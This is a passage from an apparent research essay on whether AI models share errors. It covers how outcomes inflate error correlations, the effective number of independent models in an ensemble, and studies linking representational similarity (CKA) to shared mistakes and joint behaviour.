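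This conclusion doesn't follow, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two models make forecasts that are unrelated to each other and to the outcome o, and that their forecasts p have the same variance. The correlation between their errors is

r = Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(p))

If half of the events happen, Var(o) is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, Var(p) is 0.04 and the correlation r is 0.25/0.29 ≈ 0.86. Two models that guessed at random could therefore have a higher correlation than the real models.

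Two models' forecast errors can correlate even when neither model has made a mistake. If both gave every event its exact probability, their errors would be identical and the correlation would be 1. A better test would measure the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group the outcome is constant, so the errors can correlate only if the forecasts do.

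The average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Shared outcomes alone are unlikely to produce errors this large over 568 questions, although the models might do better on a different set.

A similar problem affects a third test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs. They calculated each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human rating, then correlated the errors between models. Any quirk in the human rating therefore appears in every model's error.

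When errors do correlate, averaging several models helps less. If n models have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For n independent models it would be σ²/n. The group therefore does as well as a smaller number of independent models, which is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 5/2.6 ≈ 1.9 independent ones. Adding models raises this effective number toward a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is 2.5 here. With Spiro's correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.18 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the limit for an unlimited number of models.

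In forecasting, part of this limit comes from chance in the events themselves, which averaging more forecasts cannot remove. The formula applies to averages, not votes, although shared failures also limit how much voting can help.

### Does representational similarity predict shared errors?

If representational convergence leads to shared blind spots, pairs of models with more similar representations should have more errors in common. None of the studies described here tests this directly. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could explain their results, but they compared only the models' outputs.

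Huh and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar representations, and Goel and colleagues found that they made more similar mistakes. These findings are not enough to show that one kind of similarity affects the other, because two quantities that both rise with capability will tend to correlate across pairs of models anyway.

Usama and Chang came closest to a direct test. For each pair of language models, they divided the questions according to the two models' answers and computed CKA within each group:

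| Questions on which | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models were wrong | 0.959 |
| One was right and one was wrong | 0.935 |
| Both were right | 0.897 |
| The models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| The models gave the same answer | 0.906 |

The two models' representations were most alike on questions that both models got wrong. But they were more alike when the models gave different answers than when they gave the same answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that similar representations lead to the same answers. Because this design compares groups of questions instead of pairs of models, it can't show whether pairs with more similar representations share more errors.

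The group sizes may also have affected the scores, because CKA's chance level is higher for smaller sets of items. The differences in the table are small enough that this could explain part of them.

The similarity between models also seems to depend on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A high score from the earlier layers may therefore be weak evidence of shared errors.

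Two other studies compared pairs of models on both representations and behaviour, but they measured behaviour other than errors. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), pairs of vision models with a higher CKA more often agreed on which of three objects was the odd one out. The study derived each model's choice from the distances between its representations of the objects, so some link between CKA and agreement was almost inevitable.

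Potter, Eisape and colleagues had 23 language models play games in 276 pairs (*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, 2026). In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the pair with the most similar representations than for the pair with the least similar. More similar pairs also cooperated better in games about money, but their joint stories and poems were less novel. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance. However, 23 of the pairs matched a model with itself, which may account for part of the result.

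These games show that representational similarity can predict how two models behave together. Understanding a partner's hint probably requires similar word associations, which could also lead to shared mistakes. But two models could associate words in the same way and still have learned different facts, so the games don't establish whether models with similar representations make the same mistakes.

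To test directly whether models with more similar representations share more errors, researchers could take a large set of open models and compute a calibrated similarity score and a corrected error score for each pair. They would need to compare pairs with similar accuracies and account for developer, base model and training data as far as these are known. They would also have to check the answer keys and allow for each model appearing in many pairs. If more similar pairs still shared more errors, representational similarity would be a useful warning sign. If not, it would add little to what the models' accuracies and origins already predict.

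Such a test would leave out many of the most capable models. Outside researchers can't read the internal vectors of a closed model, because its developer offers it only as a service that returns answers. They can compare it with other models only by its outputs, using measures such as CAPA or the compression method of Tieman and Markou. To find out whether a link in open models also holds for closed ones, the developers would have to make the comparison themselves or give outsiders access to the vectors.
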